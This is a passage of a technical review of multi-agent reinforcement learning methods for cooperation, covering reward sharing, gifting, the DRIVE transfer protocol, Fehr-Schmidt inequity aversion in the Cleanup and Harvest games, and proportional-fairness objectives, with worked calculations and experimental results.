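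Gifts helped only when they came out of the giver's own reward. With no gifts, or with gifts from a budget, the harvest collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500 before recovering. When givers gave up their own reward, the harvest dipped only slightly, and the agents reached their best results nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than the other groups. But they also started shooting one another earlier, and all the groups ended up with about the same number of agents active at a time. So the recovery still depended on removing rivals, and gifting seems to have brought it forward without teaching restraint. The agents couldn't tell one another apart, so they couldn't use gifts to reward a particular agent for holding back.

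*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses gifts to make cooperation less risky while agents are still learning. The agents remain selfish, and no supervisor makes them give weight to the group's total reward.

Jiachen Yang and colleagues proposed in 2020 that agents should learn what rewards to give each other. In their method, LIO (Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents), each agent has an incentive function that sets the rewards it gives others for their actions. It adjusts these rewards so that the others learn to act in ways that raise its own reward. An agent might learn to reward a cleaner, for example, because more cleaning brings it more apples. Each agent has to observe what all the others do, which the agents in Cleanup and Harvest can't. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), Altmann, Phan and colleagues found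 that LIO produced a lot of cooperation in a standard Prisoner's Dilemma but became less reliable when they altered the game's rewards.

D3C, a 2022 method by Ian Gemp and colleagues, learns how much of each agent's reward to mix into every other agent's. The agents adjust this mixture as they learn to play, aiming to improve the worst equilibrium they might reach. In the example of the two drivers, this aim would count against a full team reward, which adds a bad equilibrium. Willis and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that D3C is also designed to keep transfers small, which may lead to a poorer group result. In the D3C paper's experiments with multi-step games, the agents did worse than the best cooperative policies. Even if the price of anarchy is perfect, meaning that the worst equilibrium is as good for the group as any possible outcome, agents may fail to coordinate when there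 are several equally good equilibria.

Agents decide on a fixed share once, before the game starts. Gifts and learned payments are more flexible, but an agent has to decide how much to give in every situation.

### What happens when rewards change

Reward transfers of a fixed size can stop working when the environment's rewards change. In Altmann and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets −3. The earlier method MATE has agents reward cooperation with tokens, and in this game a token must be worth at least 1. If every reward becomes ten times as large, the token must be worth at least 10, but the agents still send 1.

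Sharing a fixed fraction of the reward avoids this problem. If all rewards are ten times as large, the reward an agent gives up by cooperating and the benefit to others both grow tenfold, so the self-interest level stays the same.

Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, adjusts the size of each transfer automatically. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The agent adds the lowest reply to its training reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent. If one player keeps exploiting a cooperator, the exploiter reports its reward of 0, and the cooperator replies with −3 − 0 = −3. This swaps their rewards, so the exploiter trains on −3 and the cooperator on 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

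The experimenters tested DRIVE in four games, including Harvest with twelve agents, and ran each method 20 times. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE produced the most cooperation in the two larger games, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. They then made the rewards grow steadily, grow in jumps, shrink towards zero, or rise and fall. DRIVE was largely unaffected except for brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. MATE did worse in nearly every case, and LIO did worse in every game except one. These changes applied equally to every agent, so the tests don't show what would happen if only some agents' rewards changed.

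### A principal that sets the share

An outsider with its own interests could also set the share. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, trained a separate learner, the principal, to offer two agents a contract. At each step, the principal offered both agents the same share of what they collected and kept the rest. Acting carried a penalty, and one agent earned more than the other for the same work, which the principal could not observe directly.

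The agents collected coins on a grid, earning 1 for a coin of their own colour and 0.2 for the other colour, before adjustment for ability. The experimenters compared a principal rewarded only for its own income, a fixed contract, and a principal that also lost reward when incomes differed. The penalty took the principal's own income into account. Otherwise, the principal could have avoided it by leaving both agents with nothing.

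| Contract | Total income | Equality (1 is fully equal) | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by a selfish principal | 3.4 | 0.200 | −0.2 |
| Fixed | 45.5 | 0.947 | 11.2 |
| Set by a principal penalised for inequality | 45.5 | 0.992 | 14.7 |

The selfish principal offered the agents so little that they barely covered their costs, and the total collapsed. Penalising inequality prevented this and left the poorest party better off than under the fixed contract. But the fixed contract produced the same total and divided it almost equally, so learning the contract added less than a comparison with the selfish principal would suggest. When the principal valued the agents' total income instead of equality, the results varied widely with how much weight it gave that income.

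### Why an agent may stop sharing

A sharing agreement is itself a social dilemma if agents can leave it freely. If the five players in the contribution game agree to keep half of their rewards, all of them give and each ends up with 3. If one player then keeps its entire reward but still receives a share of everyone else's, it gets 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. Now that it no longer shares, it also does slightly better by keeping its unit. Its individual reward rises to 3.4 and the others' falls to 2.4 each, so after sharing it has 4.6 and the other four have 2.1 each. If everyone stops sharing, nobody gives, and each player has 1.

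DRIVE has the same problem. An agent that exploits a cooperator loses reward only if it takes part in the exchange and applies the penalty to itself. If it ignores the protocol, it trains on the reward of 0 it gets for exploiting its partner, which is more than the −1 it would get for cooperating. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent gains no stable advantage by just withholding its reports, since it also loses some of the benefits of the exchange. But they acknowledge that false replies can impose unjustified penalties, and that cooperation may break down if nobody follows the rules.

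One solution is an agreement that takes effect only if everyone signs and that nobody can leave afterwards. In the contribution game, a player that refuses ends up with 1 instead of 3, so it has a reason to sign. But in Chicken, a player that expects its opponent to cooperate has a reason to refuse, because it can get 4 by defecting and only 3 under a sharing agreement that secures mutual cooperation. Willis and colleagues conclude that for any such agreement, a player could hold beliefs about the others that make signing irrational.

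Someone or something also has to enforce the agreement. Willis and colleagues suggest courts for people and companies, and smart contracts, programs that pay automatically when set conditions are met. Artificial agents might also submit programs to act for them, which other agents' programs could inspect before agreeing to cooperate. All these methods require rewards that agents can transfer and that everyone values equally. A designer who trains all the agents can avoid the problem by writing s into the training code, where no agent can change it.

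## Inequity aversion as a training reward

Reward sharing moves reward from one agent to another. Inequity aversion subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward without giving the amount to another agent, so inequality lowers the group's total training reward.

### The formula from behavioural economics

The economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed this penalty in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) to explain a puzzle about how people behave in laboratory games. In the experiments they collected on contribution games like the one described earlier, 73% of 1,042 subjects gave nothing in the last round. But in an experiment where players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80% gave everything in the last round. Selfish players would give nothing in either version, because they would have no reason to pay to punish anyone once the contributions were in.

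Fehr and Schmidt supposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes. If player i receives xᵢ in a group of n players, its utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [α/(n − 1)] × Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [β/(n − 1)] × Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over the other players. The weight α measures envy, the dislike of having less than others, and β measures guilt, the dislike of having more. Dividing by n − 1 stops the penalties from growing with the size of the group. Inequality between two other players doesn't affect a player's penalties.

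Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They also assumed that β is at least 0 and below 1. In a two-player game, a richer player with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With β = 1, the richer player would be willing to throw the dollar away to reduce its lead, which Fehr and Schmidt considered very implausible. They set no upper limit on α, the weight on envy. A player with α = 4 is willing to give up $1 if this takes $1.25 from a richer player.

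### Guilt in the contribution game

Suppose the other four players in the contribution game all give. A player who also gives receives 3, like everyone else, and has no penalty. A player who keeps its unit receives 3.4 while the others receive 2.4, so it is ahead of each of them by 1 and its utility is 3.4 − β. Giving is therefore better if β is above 0.4.

If k of the other four players keep their units, giving changes a player's utility by

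β(4 − k)/4 − αk/4 − 0.4

| Other players who keep | Guilt needed with no envy | Guilt needed if α = β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.4 | above 0.4 |
| 1 | above 0.53 | above 0.8 |
| 2 | above 0.8 | no amount is enough |
| 3 | above 1.6 | no amount is enough |
| 4 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

A team reward made giving worth 0.4 more than keeping, whatever the others did. Guilt makes giving worthwhile only if enough others give, which turns the contribution game into a kind of stag hunt where everyone giving and everyone keeping are both equilibria. Envy discourages giving, because a player who gives while others keep ends up with less than they do. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that α is at least as large as β, two selfish players out of five are enough to stop the other three from giving.

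Envy becomes useful when players can fine one another. In Cleanup and Harvest, the beam takes 50 from its target and 1 from its sender, so the sender loses 0.02 for each unit of damage. Suppose players in the contribution game could impose fines of any size at the same ratio. If four players give and one keeps, a giver can give up 0.02 to fine the keeper 1.02, which leaves both with 2.38. The keeper would have done better by giving, because it would then have received 3.

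Fehr and Schmidt proved that a single enforcer in a group of five prefers to impose this fine if each unit of damage costs it less than α/[4(1 + α)]. If a unit costs 0.02, α must only exceed about 0.09. One such player can get four selfish players to give if its own guilt weight is at least 0.4, which makes it willing to give too. There can still be an equilibrium where everyone keeps, but Fehr and Schmidt argue that players would naturally settle on the one where everyone gives, because it is the best equilibrium that treats them all alike.

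### From one payoff to a running comparison

The formula assumes that each player receives one payoff at the end. In Harvest, agents eat apples at different moments. If one agent eats an apple at step 10 and another eats one at step 11, a comparison at each step would register two inequalities, even though both agents have had one apple. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running score in which old rewards gradually fade:

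eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is agent i's individual reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a number that controls how quickly the score fades. The training reward applies Fehr and Schmidt's penalties to these scores:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − [α/(N − 1)] × Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − [β/(N − 1)] × Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

The equation in the 2018 paper has a typo in the guilt term, where both scores have the index j, so the version above follows the restatement by Demir and colleagues. Every agent also observes all agents' running scores at every step.

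Because the score fades gradually, the comparison counts each apple many times. An apple contributes 1 to the score at the step when the agent eats it, γλ at the next step, (γλ)² at the step after that, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − γλ). Hughes and colleagues don't report the value of γλ. If it was 0.95, each apple contributed a total of 20.

This changes what the weights mean. The strongest results came from a guilt weight (β) of 0.05 and an envy weight of 5. An agent that stays ahead of everyone loses 0.05 of reward about 20 times for each apple, which adds up to 1, the apple's full value. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, a player with a guilt weight of 1 would throw a dollar away. The 0.05 is therefore not directly comparable to the 0.4 that the contribution game requires.

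By the same calculation, the envy weight of 5 has the effect of a weight of 100. When one of four rivals eats an apple and stays ahead of the envious agent, the agent's training reward falls by 5/4 × 20 = 25 in total, so giving up 1 unit of reward to fine that rival can be worthwhile.

### Why guilt works in Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C. In Cleanup, five guilty agents reached a much higher collective return than five selfish ones, and two of them consistently cleaned the river.

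An agent that eats apples while others clean scores higher than they do and incurs a guilt penalty. It can reduce the penalty fastest by cleaning, because it then stops adding to its own score and helps grow apples for the others. The penalty therefore encourages the cleaning that the group needs. Most of the group needs to have this penalty, however, because a selfish agent would eat the extra apples.

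Guilt doesn't explain how cleaning starts. If no agent cleans, none of them can eat, so all the scores are 0 and no agent gets a guilt penalty. Some agent has to clean by chance first, just as with a team reward.

Envy didn't increase cooperation in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine a free-rider, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. The free-rider might learn to stay out of range instead of cleaning. Envy also penalises the cleaners, who earn less reward than the agents in the orchard, just as it penalised a player who gave while others kept.

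A recent experiment supports the finding about guilt but shows how delicate the weights are. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, retrained the inequity-averse agents of 2018 with PPO on a map that every agent could see in full. They chose the weights on three training runs and then tested them on eight new ones. The table gives the mean collective return in Cleanup, with 95% confidence intervals:

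| Agents | Individual reward | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 ± 206 | 820 ± 37 |
| 5 | 248 ± 198 | 964 ± 107 |
| 7 | 313 ± 193 | 345 ± 296 |

Inequity aversion clearly helped groups of three and five agents, but with seven agents any benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. The best settings for three and seven agents were an envy weight of 0 and a guilt weight of 0.03, which fits the earlier finding that envy does not help in this game.

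With stronger guilt, agents in the groups of five stopped eating apples altogether. Mohamed and colleagues explain that an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. The calculation above suggests why the change is so abrupt. Once the repeated penalties for an apple add up to more than 1, an agent that is ahead gets a higher training reward by leaving the apple on the tree, even if nobody else ever eats it. An agent that eats nothing also has no reason to clean, except to help others, who may not be eating either.

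### Why envy works in Harvest

In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, and one envious agent out of five was enough to keep the orchard productive. When another agent overharvested, it earned more reward than the envious agent, which then fined it. The others learned to harvest less because the fines came when and where they took too much.

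This is close to Fehr and Schmidt's case of a single enforcer among selfish players, but the fines are much cruder. Their enforcer removes just enough of the offender's earnings to make the two equal, whereas the beam always removes 50 reward, even from an agent that is only three apples ahead. Hughes and colleagues found that the group ate many more apples but lost so much reward in fines that its collective return improved much less than its harvest. People in laboratory games also waste a lot of money punishing one another.

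Guilt gives a poor signal in Harvest because cooperation there means leaving apples unpicked. Hughes and colleagues point out that whether an agent is ahead depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changes quickly. Picking an apple from a dense patch, where it soon grows back, incurs the same guilt penalty as picking the last apple in a patch. Five agents that strip the orchard equally fast incur no penalty, because it depends on differences between their scores. In Cleanup, by contrast, free-riding puts the eaters ahead of the cleaners, so the penalty applies to them.

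Mohamed and colleagues got a very different result in Harvest with seven inequity-averse agents. The mean collective return was −1,935, compared with 211 for agents trained on individual rewards. Only fines can make the return negative. The 95% interval was ±4,576, which is almost exactly what eight runs would produce if one lost about 15,500 and the other seven ended near 0. A loss that size takes at least 300 hits in an episode. The agents therefore seem to have fired at one another constantly in one run and harvested hardly anything in several others.

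Making every agent envious may cause the firing. A fine of 50 puts its target far behind, which gives an envious target a strong reason to fire back. A selfish target has no such reason, because firing lowers its own reward by 1 and brings it no direct gain. The experiments also differed in group size, learning algorithm and how much of the map the agents saw, so they don't show which difference mattered, only that an envy penalty that gets one group to protect its orchard can ruin another group.

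### The penalty as an early warning

Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion changes agents' incentives and also helps them with credit assignment. *Inequity aversion improves credit assignment in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) makes the same claim, starting from the long delay between free-riding and the harm it does to the group.

When an agent eats an apple it should have left on the tree, the resulting loss can come so late that discounting almost erases it. The guilt penalty starts immediately, and if γλ is 0.95, half of it arrives within 14 steps. The agent can therefore learn to eat less without learning that eating the apple helped strip the patch bare. Envy penalizes the offender indirectly, by giving another agent a reason to fine it immediately.

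To test this explanation, the experimenters delayed the penalties. Guilt then no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer helped in Harvest. Unless a delay is long enough for discounting to matter, it hardly changes which policy earns the most in total, so an agent that learned perfectly would still cooperate. The agents' failure to do so is good evidence that the change in incentives wasn't enough and that they needed a prompt signal.

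The test is weaker evidence that the penalty works by standing in for future harm, because almost any training signal is harder to learn from when it arrives late. If a designer directly penalized agents for picking apples in sparse patches, delaying those penalties would probably make them ineffective too. The test shows that the penalty has to come early, but an early penalty can still be wrong, as it is when an agent is penalized for picking an apple from a dense patch.

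### The short-term payoff argument

In their appendix, Hughes and colleagues calculate what the penalties do over a stretch of play so short that the harm from defecting hasn't arrived. A cooperator earns c, and a defector earns a larger amount, d. (The appendix uses α for guilt and β for envy, the reverse of the main text. Here β is still guilt.)

If a fraction p of a large group cooperates, guilt lowers a defector's payoff to

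d − βp(d − c)

A cooperator isn't ahead of anyone, so it still gets c. Hughes and colleagues conclude that once enough agents cooperate, cooperating yields more reward than defecting, even in the short term.

The formula gives this result only if βp is greater than 1, so β must be greater than 1, but the appendix requires only that it be positive. With a weight of 2, an agent does better by cooperating once more than half of the group cooperates, but with any weight in Fehr and Schmidt's range, cooperating is never better. The contribution game needed a weight of only 0.4 because a giver gets 0.6 of its unit back at once, while a cooperator in this calculation gets nothing back. If each apple counts 20 times, the reported weight of 0.05 is equivalent to 1, which only reaches the threshold. The short-term argument therefore doesn't fully explain why guilt worked in Cleanup. An agent that cleans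 also eats some of the apples that grow afterward, and these apples presumably made up the difference.

The calculation for envy assumes that envious agents mostly fine defectors. Suppose defectors lose D(1 − p)(d − c) and cooperators lose C(1 − p)(d − c), through fines or their own envy, with D larger than C. Cooperating then gives the higher reward when (D − C)(1 − p) is greater than 1. If D − C is 2, this holds as long as less than half of the group cooperates, and the incentive to cooperate is strongest when nobody does.

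So guilt can preserve existing cooperation, while envy can start cooperation among agents that don't yet cooperate. Hughes and colleagues use this to explain their results. In Cleanup, several agents learn to cooperate early, and guilt can then keep them cooperating. In Harvest, agents first learn to take apples, and envious agents can then fine them for it.

The explanation fits both games, but it depends heavily on the assumption about fines. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons for the assumption. Avoiding the enforcer may itself be cooperative, since an agent that stays away from a contested patch also spares its apples. Enforcers may also avoid hitting one another for fear of retaliation, though the return of −1,935 suggests that this fear isn't always enough to stop them. A peer reviewer of their paper complained that the results seemed cherry-picked because they came from selected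 games in selected settings, but raised the score after reading the reply.

### Reducing inequality by destroying apples

An agent can reduce inequality by helping whoever is behind or by harming whoever is ahead. Hughes and colleagues built three small games to see which their agents would do. Two agents collect apples in separate rooms, and one of them has a button.

| Game | Starting apples | Effect of the button | Effect on the total |
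|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate | All in the left room | Left agent sends its uneaten apples to the right room | None |
| Give | Twice as many in the left room | Left agent adds apples to the right room and keeps its own | Rises |
| Take | Twice as many in the left room | Right agent removes the left agent's uneaten apples | Falls |

Pressing the button never earns an agent more apples, and the selfish A3C agents behaved accordingly. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish agents in Dictate and Give, even though in Dictate pressing it could only reduce the number of apples they ate themselves. Dictate imitates a laboratory experiment in which one person decides how much money to give to an anonymous stranger, and most people give between 10% and 50%.

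In Take, envious agents pressed the button and destroyed the other agent's apples, although this gained them no apples. Suppose the left agent starts with 10 apples and the right agent with 5. If the right agent waits until the left agent has eaten 5 and then presses the button, both end up with 5. The equality measure E rises from 0.83 to 1, but the total number of apples eaten falls from 15 to 10.

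If the right agent presses the button immediately, it still eats 5 apples, but its neighbour eats none. The total falls to 5 and E falls to 0.5, so the outcome is more unequal than if the right agent had done nothing. A purely envious agent has no reason to wait, because its penalty is 0 whether its neighbour is level with it or far behind. With α = 5, Fehr and Schmidt's formula applied to the final totals gives the right agent −20 if it never presses the button and 5 if it presses at either time.

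A team reward would discourage an agent from pressing the button in Take, because pressing it lowers the total reward, and would encourage pressing it in Give. The fines in Harvest work like the button in Take, except that they can make up for the loss by protecting the orchard. Guilty agents that stop eating also reduce inequality wastefully, because they give up apples that might not be eaten by anyone else.

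### Why the experiments had no team-reward baseline

Hughes and colleagues compared inequity-averse agents only with selfish agents. They gave several reasons for not training a group on a team reward. They wanted to study how altruism emerges in individuals, and a team reward assumes it from the start. A team reward also gives agents spurious rewards, a problem that gets worse as the group grows, and leads to lazy agents. In realistic settings, the group's total reward may be private. Agents trained on a team reward are also fitted to their partners' results, which makes them harder to use in complicated tasks that mix cooperation and competition.

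The point about altruism is reasonable for research on human cooperation, where nobody can give people a common reward function, but it doesn't help a designer who controls every agent. The peer reviewer who recommended acceptance asked why such a designer wouldn't "just optimize joint rewards".

The privacy argument is hard to accept, because inequity-averse agents observe everyone's running score at every step. They could therefore work out the others' rewards and add them up. The concern about fitting agents to their partners also applies to guilty agents, which selfish partners can exploit.

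The remaining problems, spurious rewards and laziness, are real, but their effect here has to be tested by experiment. Sunehag and colleagues had demonstrated both in other games, with two agents. Team-reward agents later succeeded in *SocialJax*, but they used a different algorithm, so their success doesn't show that A3C would have succeeded in 2018. Hughes and colleagues could have tested a team reward with the agents and games they already had. They had even used a small group reward to train cooperators for their diagram of Cleanup.

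Later researchers have made closer comparisons. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* uses both an averaged team reward and inequity aversion as baselines. Mohamed and colleagues trained some agents to value the others' average running score as well as their own reward, which is closer to reward sharing than to a full team reward. In Cleanup with five agents, these benevolent agents had a collective return of 1,530, compared with 964 for inequity-averse agents. In Harvest with seven agents, the benevolent agents had 657 and the inequity-averse agents had −1,935.

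Income was unevenly divided within the benevolent groups. In Cleanup, the poorest benevolent agent earned nothing, while the poorest inequity-averse agent earned 96. In Harvest, one benevolent agent collected about 560 of the group's 657. A team-reward baseline in 2018 might therefore have shown a higher collective return than inequity aversion but, at least in Cleanup, a less equal division of the apples.

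## Inequity aversion with unequal roles, hidden rewards and mixed preferences

The inequity-averse agents of 2018 all had the same abilities and could observe one another's running scores. Their penalties disappeared only when everyone's score was equal. But in many groups, some members can earn more than others, rewards are private, and the designer may not want equal incomes. Later designs change how agents compare scores to allow for these conditions, or give agents different attitudes towards one another.

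### When one agent can earn more than another

Suppose two agents work in separate orchards, and neither affects the other's harvest. Agent A can collect 10 apples and agent B only 2. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula with a guilt weight of 0.5, A's training reward for collecting all 10 is 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6, so A loses 4 for work that harms nobody. With a guilt weight of 1.2, that reward falls to 0.4, and A does better by stopping at 2 apples, which gives a reward of 2. The penalty can easily become that strong in games with many steps, because the running comparison counts each apple many times.

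Envy can do more damage. With an envy weight of 1, B's training reward is 2 − 8 = −6. If B can give up 1 apple to destroy 8 of A's, B has 1 left and A has 2, and B's training reward rises to 0. Together they now have 3 apples instead of 12.

Demir and colleagues give an example in which the comparison also treats the victim as the offender. Two prisoners can each stay silent or betray the other, and one of them has a previous conviction that adds 5 years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays the other, who stays silent, the betrayer serves 5 years and the victim serves 3. The victim gets the guilt penalty because the victim's sentence is shorter.

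Their remedy is to measure each agent's running score against that agent's own range:

adjusted score = (current score − lowest score so far) / (highest score so far − lowest score so far)

If the prisoners' full ranges are known, the betrayer now has an adjusted score of 1 and the victim 0. In the orchards, A and B both score 1 when they do as well as they can, so neither gets a penalty. Demir and colleagues also multiply each agent's guilt and envy weights by its own factor, so that agents with more influence on the others can have stronger social preferences.

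The adjustment uses the scores an agent has had, which may be far below what it could achieve. If a rival always keeps an able agent away from the apples, so that the agent never scores above 2, a score of 2 counts as complete success. The formula treats this agent the same as one that is less able.

Demir and colleagues tested the changes with independent Q-learners in two grid games, running each method ten times. In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours, and each is harmed when the other takes a coin of its colour. In the unequal version, one agent gets 0.5 per coin and loses 1 when harmed, while the other gets 1.5 and loses 3. Selfish agents took coins of both colours and had an average return of zero. This is expected, because a coin gives its collector 1 on average, but half of the coins belong to the other agent, which loses an average of 2. Inequity aversion helped somewhat,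 and the corrected version led both agents to collect only their own coins.

In Harvest with ten agents, half earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. Agents could fire a beam that removed its target from the game for 25 steps. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under a different penalty for unequal rewards, both types fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low earners were targeting the high earners to close the reward gap. With the corrected comparisons, the difference in time out of the game disappeared and returns rose.

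These results support the diagnosis better than they support each part of the remedy. The experimenters only tested their changes all together, and they set the individual factors by hand. In one version of Coins, when one agent took the wrong coin, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps. This agent's action was more powerful than its ordinary partner's, but its factor was lower (8 compared with 13.5). The factors seem more likely to have been tuned than set by a rule about influence.

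### Cooperation without seeing other agents' rewards

Demir and colleagues also removed the need for every agent to see every score at every step. Each agent receives the adjusted scores of the agents it can see, along with their most recent information about the others. But agents still have to report their scores, and nothing prevents them from lying.

Mohamed and colleagues propose a method in which agents never learn one another's rewards. Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applies this model to another agent's observations and actions. If eating an apple has always given it a reward of 1, it assumes the other agent also received 1 for eating an apple. It adds these estimates into running scores, which replace the true scores in the training reward. Mohamed and colleagues call this a self-referenced preference.

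During training, each agent receives everything the other agents observe and do, but not their rewards. Sharing this much would be a demanding requirement for cars from competing manufacturers. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

An agent must also have experienced a reward before it can recognise that reward in another agent's situation. An agent that only cleans the river may forget what apples are worth, so the method keeps retraining the model on stored examples of past rewards.

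Mohamed and colleagues correct the misleading comparison between eaters and cleaners in Cleanup by adding the reward that an agent would expect to earn from the other's position. A cleaner in a nearly clean river then no longer seems so far behind, because apples will soon grow.

In Cleanup with five agents, inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards and this look-ahead had a collective return of about 1,350. Inequity-averse agents that observed the true rewards but had no look-ahead collected less, and their poorest member earned less than half as much. Hiding the rewards probably didn't cause the improvement, because only the first group had the look-ahead. The result still shows that the estimates were good enough to support cooperation.

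Estimates worked equally well in Escape Room, a game of at most five steps. With five agents, the door opens only if three pull a lever at the same time. Each of those three loses 1 and the two at the door receive 10 each, so the best possible total is 17. Selfish agents never pulled the lever, but some of the self-referenced agents reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards. The same agents pulled the lever in every episode. When the experimenters added a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes, the agents shared the work, but the group's total was well below 17.

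In Harvest, self-referenced agents that valued the others' average reward had about twice the collective return of selfish agents, but a lower return than agents with the same preference and access to true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues explain that the reward model relied on visual features the policy had learned for another purpose, and that the fines of 50 dominated what the reward model learned.

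The best Harvest result came from using the estimates only to decide how strongly to reinforce each action, leaving the training reward unchanged. This method suits agents that value others' success, but not inequity-averse agents. If the training reward doesn't include the inequity penalty, being ahead doesn't reduce an agent's return, so the agent has no reason to avoid being ahead.

When each agent could see only a 15 × 15 window, cooperation collapsed among agents that used inequity aversion with the look-ahead, although their reward estimates were as accurate as before. The look-ahead now had agents judging another agent's prospects from a window on a different part of the map, so they reacted to gaps that didn't exist. Adding the look-ahead to agents that saw the true rewards also ruined their cooperation. Agents that valued others' average reward and used the reward estimates only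 to reinforce actions continued to cooperate.

In a last test, two of the five agents in Cleanup received 2 per apple instead of 1. A self-referenced agent can't detect this difference, because it values everyone's apples as it values its own. The self-referenced groups had about the same collective return as groups with true rewards, and their poorest member did better. Agents of both kinds ate similar numbers of apples, so those with the higher reward got about twice the return. For Demir and colleagues, such a gap needs no correction, since both kinds of agents are doing equally well by their own standards. Self-referenced agents don't correct the gap either, but only because they can't see it. Self-reference wouldn't help agent A in the orchards, whose 10 apples are visible.

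### Sum, equality or proportional fairness

A designer who can compare rewards must still decide which outcome is best. Suppose two agents can divide the work in Cleanup in three ways:

| Arrangement | A earns | B earns | Sum | Difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B does all the cleaning | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| A does some of the cleaning | 7 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 21 |
| They take strict turns and waste time walking | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

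A team reward favours the first arrangement, which has the highest sum. A designer who cares only about equality chooses the last. Proportional fairness chooses the arrangement with the highest product, which is the same as the highest sum of logarithms:

log(A's reward) + log(B's reward)

An outcome is proportionally fair if switching to any alternative would bring total percentage gains no larger than the total percentage losses. Moving from the second arrangement to the first would give A 43% more and B 67% less, and moving from the second to the last would reduce both rewards, so the second is better than either.

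Proportional fairness also works when roles differ only in the scale of their rewards, and it doesn't require knowing anyone's range. If A's apples were worth five times as much, all three products would be five times as large, so the choice would stay the same.

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, turned this idea into a training method. Agent i learns to maximise

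log Vᵢ + α × (sum of log Vⱼ over the other agents)

Here V is an agent's expected return and α is the weight on the other agents. With α = 0 each agent optimizes only its own return, and with α = 1 all agents have the same objective. Since the slope of log V is 1/V, a small gain for an agent with an expected return of 1 counts ten times as much as the same gain for an agent with an expected return of 10. The logarithm requires positive returns, so the method doesn't directly apply to games where fines can make returns negative.

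Xu and colleagues also calculate how much altruism makes mutual cooperation stable in a two-player dilemma. Let R be the reward for mutual cooperation, T the reward for exploiting a cooperator and S the exploited player's reward. Cooperation is stable if α is at least

log(T/R) / log(R/S)

If R is 3, T is 4 and S is 1, α has to be 0.26. Without the logarithms, it would have to be 0.5. Proportional fairness makes exploitation less attractive because the victim loses two thirds of its reward.

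In this example, the same property that protects cooperation also makes it harder to start. Suppose mutual defection gives each player 2. A player that switches to cooperation alone falls to 1, while its partner rises to 4. Under proportional fairness, the halving and the doubling cancel when α is 1, and the switch is unattractive at any lower value. Without the logarithms, α = 0.5 is again enough.

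The learning experiment compared proportional fairness with the sum of rewards in Cleanup, using seven agents with separate networks. By the end of training, the group trained on proportional fairness collected about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. The group trained on the sum collected about 40, only two of its agents ate any, and its equality measure E was about 0.2.

The best policies for the sum must collect at least as many apples as the best policies for any other goal, so the agents trained on the sum collected fewer because they failed to find those policies. Xu and colleagues suggest that each agent received too much reward unrelated to its own actions, and that dividing by expected returns reduces this noise. They trained for only 300,000 steps, whereas Mohamed and colleagues used 5 million in the same game, so the comparison may mostly reflect how quickly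 the agents learned early on. Episodes lasted only 100 steps. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no proof that their algorithm converges.

Groups with α = 0.7 collected the most apples. Full altruism (α = 1) led to the lowest total and the least equal division among the values tested, so it was not the best setting even for proportional fairness. Groups with α = 0.2 also harvested less than those with α = 0.7, apparently because they had too little reason to clean.

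The choice of measure also affects which agents look best. Mohamed and colleagues scored groups by the geometric mean of the members' returns, which rises with the product of those returns. In Cleanup, the agents that valued others' true rewards collected the most in total, but their geometric mean was only 70, because the two poorest of the five did 96% of the cleaning. The inequity-averse agents that used estimates instead collected about 12% less in total but had a geometric mean of 270.

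### Combining altruism and fairness

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* uses one formula for a range of goals, from the highest total to the highest minimum. For two agents, the utility is

U = [α × (own return)^ρ + (1 − α) × (other's return)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α measures selfishness, so a lower value means more altruism, and ρ controls how much inequality matters. The returns are the agents' future rewards, whereas ordinary inequity aversion compares rewards they have already received.

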